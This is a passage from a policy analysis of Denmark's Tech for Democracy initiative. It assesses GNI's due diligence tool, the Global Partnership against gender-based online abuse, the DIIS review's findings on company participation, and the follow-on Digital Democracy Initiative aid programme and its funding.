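The tool divides the industry into segments and lists the main human rights issues and a set of due diligence questions for each, as GNI explains in *Taking an Ecosystem-wide Approach to Human Rights Due Diligence*. A company finds its own segment, works through the questions, and then looks at the segments connected to it. GNI illustrates this with a hypothetical company that sells software over the internet. Suppose such a company sells case-management software, rents computing power from a cloud provider and has a police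 force among its customers. The cloud provider should consider how it would respond to government demands for stored data. The software company should ask what its program allows the police to do, and each company needs to know something about the other's answer.

GNI argues on the *Across the Stack Tool* website that many human rights problems in technology are "system-wide, not company-specific". That seems right for surveillance, where the company that makes a component may never deal with the people being watched. However, the tool assigns questions, which is much weaker than assigning duties, and it has no way to check a company's answers. A company could even use the map to argue that a problem is someone else's responsibility, although a civil society group could use it to show what that company is responsible for.

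The published example is hypothetical, so it shows how a company could use the tool, but not whether any company has changed anything because of it. The coalition's part in creating the tool is also uncertain. *Taking an ecosystem approach to emerging HRDD requirements* (2023), the programme entry for a session at the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum, describes the tool as a central resource developed under the coalition. GNI writes that its own working group on due diligence created it. Both accounts can be true because GNI belonged to the coalition, but GNI might have built something similar without the coalition.

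### The partnership against online abuse of women

The Global Partnership has the longest list of outputs but is the hardest to credit to Tech for Democracy. The United States launched it in March 2022 with Australia, Denmark, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. ShareAmerica, a US government outlet, described Denmark and the United States as its leaders. Crockett and Vogelstein of the White House Gender Policy Council wrote in *Launching the Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse* (2022) that the launch fulfilled a promise from Biden's election campaign. They did not mention Tech for Democracy. The partnership would very likely have existed without the Danish initiative, though Danish diplomats helped to found and run it.

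Its members set out to agree on shared principles, support programmes against abuse and improve data on how common it is. They published a collection of good practices during the Year of Action. SVRI, a research network on violence against women that now supports the partnership, also lists a 2023 overview of the field, a conference report on disinformation about women, guidance written with the UN Population Fund for aid programmes, and a shared 2024 research agenda. Members also issued joint statements, which show how the group changed over time.

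Denmark and the United States both signed the *Global Partnership Statement on Gendered Disinformation* (2024) that September. In November, both signed the UK government's *Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment and Abuse* statement, which called for better protection of children from abuse that can continue into adulthood. In February 2025, the month after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, twelve governments, including Denmark but not the United States, asked for attention to women's rights at an international AI summit in Paris. In *Global Partnership calls for gender to be an integral part* (2025), they warned that AI systems trained on biased data can reproduce discrimination in hiring and medical treatment, and urged developers to build in safety from the start.

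In December, eleven governments signed the *Statement of the Global Partnership for Action on Gender-Based Online Harassment* (2025). Denmark and the United States were not among them. The statement concerns sexual images shared without consent, including images made with AI. The signatories supported criminal laws against distributing such images and asked platforms to prevent people from re-uploading the same image elsewhere.

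France, South Korea and Sweden did not sign in November 2024 but signed the next two statements, so a missing signature does not prove that a country has left. However, the French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on preventing and responding to non-consensual intimate image (NCII) abuse* (2025) refers to the eleven signatories as "the members". Neither Denmark nor the United States seems to have announced a departure. The United States did not sign two statements in a row, which fits its wider withdrawal from human rights bodies. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the Trump administration left the UN Human Rights Council and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom. Denmark's absence is harder to explain, because Denmark had signed in February 2025, after the American change of policy.

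The partnership still exists. Chile and the United Kingdom now chair it, and SVRI has run a research hub for it since March 2025. It is unclear whether the partnership has reduced abuse. It has urged companies and governments to act, but its statements are not binding. The clearest legal change that Crockett and Vogelstein described was an American law allowing people to sue over the sharing of their intimate images. That law was enacted in the week the partnership launched, so the partnership cannot have caused it.

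### Surveys, roundtables and local projects

Over 7,000 civil society organisations from more than 100 countries answered the Will for the Web survey about the obstacles they face online, and more than half agreed to take part in a second round about what they wanted from the digital future. But if most of them answered online, the survey would have missed many groups with the worst internet access, whose problems it was meant to document.

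The Digital Rights Alliance brought together national human rights institutions from more than 20 countries. These public bodies have a mandate to protect human rights, but many lack the skills to investigate technology, as the Danish Institute for Human Rights explained in *Ensuring human rights compliant use of technology*. Members could share expertise, and the alliance developed a tool to help each institution define its role online. An institution that learns to examine a government algorithm could use that skill for years, but the number of members does not show how many have done so.

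After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Danish foreign ministry and International Media Support arranged closed online roundtables between Ukrainian officials, civil society groups and large technology companies. Participants discussed disinformation, cyberattacks and demands for censorship. They suggested that companies work with local fact-checkers and set up special centres to monitor their platforms where the risk was high. According to Fejerskov and colleagues, some concrete measures followed, including efforts to identify and amplify credible voices. These measures are closer to changed behaviour than most of the coalitions' results, but outsiders cannot tell which companies acted, or whether they had already planned to, because the meetings were closed.

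Partners also ran small local projects. ActionAid Denmark taught young people in rural Nigeria to use WhatsApp for organising, while Global Focus supported projects in Central America, Uganda and Egypt. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) worked in Peru, Tunisia, Pakistan and Kenya. In Kenya, UNDP studied its fact-checking platform, iVerify, before and after an election. It then produced guiding principles and a framework for monitoring the platform's effect, which could improve how iVerify is used in later elections. Fejerskov and colleagues give no figures on whether Kenyan voters believed fewer falsehoods, which would be difficult to measure.

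### The target the ministry missed

The ministry had also planned a partnership with companies, non-governmental organisations and like-minded countries to monitor digitally driven violence, including potential genocide. In its account of this target, *KPI 12*, it lists the action coalitions as achievements but calls the lack of a coalition on monitoring potential genocide "a notable omission". It admits that "we have not yet had the impact that was envisioned" and says it remains committed to the subject.

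The admission is narrower than the target, which covered digitally driven violence in general. The Global Partnership addresses one form of such violence through principles, research and joint statements, but it does not track attacks or threats as they develop. The ministry therefore appears to have missed most of this target. The target was also one of the most demanding things Denmark could have asked of technology companies, because outsiders can hardly monitor violence on a platform unless the company shares its data.

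## What participants said and what lasted

In interviews for the DIIS review by Fejerskov and colleagues, most participants thought that working together had been worthwhile. They also said that few companies had invested much, that a year had been too short and that political support had come and gone. The review ends with a warning that the initiative could wither unless the Danish government made it a priority again.

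### What participants valued

Participants valued the new contacts most. Tech for Democracy gave them a meeting place that no single type of organisation could easily have built. Civil society groups gained access to policymakers, and companies could draw on what those groups knew about democracy and human rights. Outside the coalitions, members of more than 20 Danish civil society organisations formed a working group, and 90 experts from 40 countries sat on two international advisory groups.

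Many coalitions began with partners who already knew each other, but Fejerskov and colleagues thought it unlikely that they would have collaborated as deeply without the initiative. They could test this judgement only against what participants told them. It is more plausible for the Digital Rights Alliance, a new network of national human rights institutions, than for the Global Partnership on online abuse, which the United States had its own reasons to launch. Many organisations also made technology and democracy a strategic priority, which allowed them to spend more on the subject than the initiative provided.

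Denmark benefited too. It could push some agendas that larger countries would have found difficult, and the Tech Ambassador's network let it bring together people whom other agencies could not. Fejerskov and colleagues concluded that Denmark had strengthened its position in transatlantic and wider international relations. Participants praised the ministry's officials as flexible and open, but some critics thought the ambassador's office was too close to the technology sector. Denmark could also have cooperated far more with multilateral bodies.

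### Company participation and the "resonance dilemma"

Some companies were deeply involved and others only "cursorily". Coalitions without existing contacts in the industry struggled to start a conversation, and bringing companies in took a lot of lobbying. Parts of the industry spoke well of the initiative, but few companies set aside resources for events or joint work. Those that did were very engaged and said they had learned from it. Microsoft, which joined two coalitions, may have been one of them, but the interviews are anonymous.

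The timing was also bad because technology companies were cutting their ethics and human rights teams, as Twitter had done, and these employees were probably the most likely to attend a coalition meeting. Some civil society participants became more cautious about technology. One said their coalition had started by asking how technology could support its work and finished by asking "how it can do no harm".

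Fejerskov and colleagues see a deeper problem in trying to cooperate with an industry while criticising it. The initiative starts from human rights, but parts of the industry make money by acquiring people's private data, which can violate those rights if done underhandedly. A company can train its staff or meet activists without changing that business, but it would have a strong reason to refuse if Denmark asked it to collect much less data. This conflict leads to what they call the resonance dilemma, in which easy agreement is a sign of modest change. A ministry that needs companies to attend its meetings will be tempted to ask for things they can easily accept.

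The argument is persuasive, but it has exceptions. A company might accept an expensive change because it expects a law to require it soon, or because its competitors have agreed to do the same. The cost of a promise also depends on the company. A company that sells subscriptions could agree to strict limits on advertising data at little cost, while the same limits would transform a social media company. So it is more useful to ask what a change would cost each company that agrees to it than to count how many companies agree. The published record of Tech for Democracy contains few promises that look expensive for the companies that made them.

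Fejerskov and colleagues still supported working with companies, but advised Denmark to use "a firm hand more so than pats on the back". They wanted stronger regulation, which they called "as necessary as it is scant", and suggested involving more small and medium-sized companies, since cooperation may be easier with companies that already share the initiative's aims. This runs into their own dilemma, because such companies probably have the least to change. Involving them could still be useful if they showed that a less intrusive product can make money, which would weaken a larger company's claim that it has no alternative.

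### Unequal roles and too little time

Organisations from developing countries signed the pledge in large numbers. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, had nine signatories each, more than any European country except Denmark. But such organisations less often had central roles in the coalitions. According to Fejerskov and colleagues, the coalitions mainly used them because they were close to local communities, for instance to carry out pilot projects. People who already have attention tend to get more of it on a shared platform unless organisers deliberately correct for this.

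*KPI 14*, an account by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador of one of its targets, presents the work more favourably. The target was to strengthen civil society's digital resilience in developing countries, and the office cites the pledge, its work with UNDP and an initiative that gathered more than 120 "influential voices". These are activities, and none of them shows whether an activist in Kenya or Pakistan is now better protected against surveillance.

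The initiative's language also caused difficulties. Fejerskov and colleagues thought the initiative had sometimes taken its democratic values for granted, without asking what democracy means outside the West. Some coalitions working in developing countries talked about inclusion and participation instead, because this made it easier to find partners. Fejerskov and colleagues recommended a more pragmatic approach that left room for talks with governments that do not share Denmark's view of democracy.

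Nearly everyone was short of time, and one interviewee said, "We needed a year of preparation before a year of action." In a single year, a coalition had to build trust between partners with different interests, find money, produce something and show that it had an effect. Some ran pilots early, while others were only ready to start as the year ended. Participants could mostly choose what to work on, which encouraged them to join, but without clear common goals some could lose track of where the initiative was going. Many organisations also paid for their own work, so progress depended on which ones had staff and money to spare.

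Fejerskov and colleagues write that political support fluctuated, "at times significantly damaging the prospect of delivering impact". They do not say who withdrew support or when. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, three months after the launch conference, was one of the crises that competed for attention.

The ministry commissioned the review and contributed to it through its project staff, whom Fejerskov and colleagues thank for their input. Most interviewees had also given time to the initiative, and some stood to gain if it continued. The most favourable findings therefore need the most caution, above all the unanimous view that Denmark was leading a promising process that "must not end as it is about to take flight". Even the complaint about political support is also a request for more of it. The findings that companies invested little and that southern organisations played a minor role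 are more credible, because they embarrassed the ministry that paid for the review. Companies that ignored Denmark's invitation might have given a different account, but Fejerskov and colleagues do not say whether they spoke to any.

### Did the momentum last?

Fejerskov and two colleagues made seven recommendations. Denmark and its partners should organise and share what they had learned, keep the collaborations going and hold signatories accountable, and coordinate with other international efforts while pressing for regulation. They should stay critical of the industry and give more influence to people who seldom have it. Denmark should also make the subject an explicit strategic priority, with staff and money, and its leaders should back it in public. The three feared that the initiative would fade without this, and wrote that such initiatives are "extremely difficult if not impossible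 to revitalize" once they have ended.

Lars Løkke Rasmussen succeeded Kofod as foreign minister in December 2022, as the Year of Action was ending. Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, now Meldgaard, stayed on as Tech Ambassador and moved from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen to prepare for a new strategy. Her office announced the move in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*.

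That strategy, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's Strategy for Tech Diplomacy* (2024), came out a year after the DIIS review. The ministry lists Tech for Democracy among past results and writes that it "culminated" with the second Summit for Democracy in 2023. The new priorities are a geopolitical dialogue with the tech industry, the governance of AI and quantum technology, security cooperation, and global norms. The ministry planned to recruit specialists in AI and quantum technology, but announced no new coalitions or follow-up of the pledge's signatories.

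The ministry still promised to defend human rights online through the UN Human Rights Council, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online. Fejerskov and colleagues had suggested that Tech for Democracy choose a concrete goal for the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. Denmark worked on the digital agreement that governments were negotiating for that summit, but planned to do so mainly through the EU. It was again handling the subject through ordinary diplomacy, in which the companies and civil society groups from the coalitions had no fixed role.

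The initiative also became less prominent on the ministry's websites. The page *Democracy* on the ambassador's old site lists it under results for 2021–2023. By mid-2026, *Current priorities* listed the four areas of the 2024 strategy without naming Tech for Democracy. In *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, a general introduction to the ambassador's work, the initiative appears only as a statistic, "200 + Democracy initiative partners".

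The pledge is still online, but the ministry has not kept its public information up to date. In November 2025 the ministry's older page on the initiative still gave the number of signatures as "more than 100", two and a half years after DIIS had counted 202. In September 2026 another ministry page still sent readers to the initiative's own website for news. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists Tech for Democracy as inactive since 2024 but the pledge as active. The directory is a weak source, since it wrongly dates the initiative's founding to 2023. Its distinction still seems about right, because nobody has withdrawn the pledge, although nobody seems to be doing much with it.

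Work from at least two coalitions, those on AI design and online abuse, continued into 2025 and 2026 with support from outside Tech for Democracy. There is little public evidence that most of the other coalitions are still active, although their members may still work together under other names. Fejerskov and colleagues noted that several coalitions were already repackaging their work to suit other funders.

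Their warning was therefore largely correct. Neglect was one cause, but the ministry had also planned the initiative around the American summits, which gave it a natural point to stop. A second phase would have required a new decision and a new budget, and the ministry put its money into an aid programme instead.

It is unclear who has been Tech Ambassador during 2026. The ministry's *Meet the Ambassador* still named Meldgaard in July. But in April the World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard* listed her as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company, though its biography of her still called her ambassador.

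### The Digital Democracy Initiative

In November 2022 Denmark's foreign ministry turned the country's 2021 summit promise on civil society into a four-year aid programme with a budget of 200 million kroner (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Digital Democracy Initiative*, 2022). The programme aims to help local groups in developing countries use digital technology to promote democracy, and to protect them from governments and others who use technology against them. Much of the money is for small grants to local organisations, including informal movements that struggle to get funding, especially in countries where democracy is in decline.

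| Recipient | Million kroner | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CIVICUS and Global Focus | 120 | Helping local groups use technology |
| Digital Defenders Partnership | 20 | Protecting civil society |
| Access Now | 20 | Protecting civil society |
| Managed by the ministry | 40 | Administration and reviews (10), thematic partnerships (15), unallocated (15) |

CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, and its Danish partner Global Focus received 120 million kroner, or 60 percent of the budget. About 102 million of this was for the project itself, and the rest was for monitoring, overheads and contingencies. The ministry expected annual spending to rise from 35 million kroner in 2023 to 59 million in 2026.

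Denmark and the European Commission launched the programme at the second Summit for Democracy on 30 March 2023, and Norway joined that December, according to the ministry's *Midterm Review of the Digital Democracy Initiative 2023-2026*. In its 2024 strategy, the ministry put the Danish government's allocation at 300 million kroner, and the total budget had reached 388.5 million by early 2026, when the ministry advertised for consultants in *Stocktaking of Results at Outcome level with Local Deep Dives*.

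If the 300 million kroner was all Danish, the EU and Norway would account for most or all of the other 88.5 million, but the ministry's advertisement does not break down the total by donor. In *Assessment of applications under the Digital Democracy Initiative (DDI)*, the consultancy NCG describes the whole 388.5 million as funded by the Danish ministry, which may only mean that the ministry manages it.

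The extra money allowed the programme to take on more partners. NCG assessed applications for a 2024 call for proposals. By April 2025, the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Enabling and amplifying action for civic space and inclusive democracy* (2025) listed four partners that were not in the original budget: the International Work Group for Indigenous Affairs, the European Partnership for Democracy, the women's fund Fondo Mujeres del Sur, and Witness, which had also been a partner in the coalition on trustworthy information.

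CIVICUS's *DDI Newsletter April 2026* (2026) describes a project under way in Brazil ahead of the 2026 elections. Two organisations, Politize! and Toda Cidadã, planned to map false claims about the elections and publish material for an audience of more than 600,000. They were also using a game, a WhatsApp chatbot and volunteers in 19 states. CIVICUS expected citizens to become better at recognising and resisting misinformation, but the newsletter came out before the vote, so it could not report whether they did.

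### How much of the money counts

The ministry calls the programme an "offshoot" of Tech for Democracy in its 2024 strategy. The description fits because the programme carries out a promise Denmark made as part of the initiative, and two of the programme's main partners, Global Focus and Access Now, had helped run Tech for Democracy events.

But in the programme document the ministry also traces the programme to lessons and partnerships from #DKforCivicSpace, an earlier Danish effort to support civil society, and to Denmark's general development strategy. It chose partners partly for their record of working with Denmark, and it would probably have kept funding some of them without Tech for Democracy, under another heading and perhaps with less money. So only part of the 388.5 million kroner can count as a result of the initiative, and the published figures do not show how much.

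The programme also continues only some of what Tech for Democracy set out to do. It funds civil society and aims for policies and standards that better respect human rights, but it is not a forum in which companies answer for their promises. For example, a group in Nigeria can use a grant to protect its accounts from hackers, but the grant gives it no new way to make a social media company change how it moderates content. Fejerskov and colleagues had welcomed the new money for civil society and asked for separate funds for international policy and regulation.

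### Reviews and a possible second phase

The ministry planned an independent mid-term review for April to June 2025. Two experts on the subject and one on financial management were to judge how the programme was performing, whether it would reach its goals on time and what should change. The plan included a field visit, probably to East Africa. The ministry does not appear to have published the result.

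In early 2026 the ministry advertised for the stocktaking, a study of what had changed because of the programme, with three or four close studies of local projects. It wanted "external validation of the results" and stronger evidence for deciding on a "possible Phase II", so it seems to have felt, after three years, that it knew too little about the programme's effects. The consultants' budget is 900,000 kroner, about 0.2 percent of the programme's total. This also covers help with designing a second phase, which they will provide only if the ministry is satisfied with the stocktaking and decides to continue.

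Denmark's change of government in June 2026 may affect that decision. Amland (2026), in *New 'four-leaf clover' government in Denmark, but no development minister*, reported that the new government would keep aid at 0.7 percent of national income, although its policy programme pointed to a more inward-looking agenda. The foreign minister is still in charge of aid, and Løkke Rasmussen kept that post, according to the ministry's page *The Minister for Foreign Affairs*. So the aid budget could still pay for a second phase, and the minister knows the programme.

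No stocktaking results or decision on a second phase appear to be public. The programme's first phase covers 2023 to 2026, while the consultants' contract runs until 31 December 2027. Local groups could face a gap in funding unless the ministry extends the first phase or decides on a second before the consultants finish.
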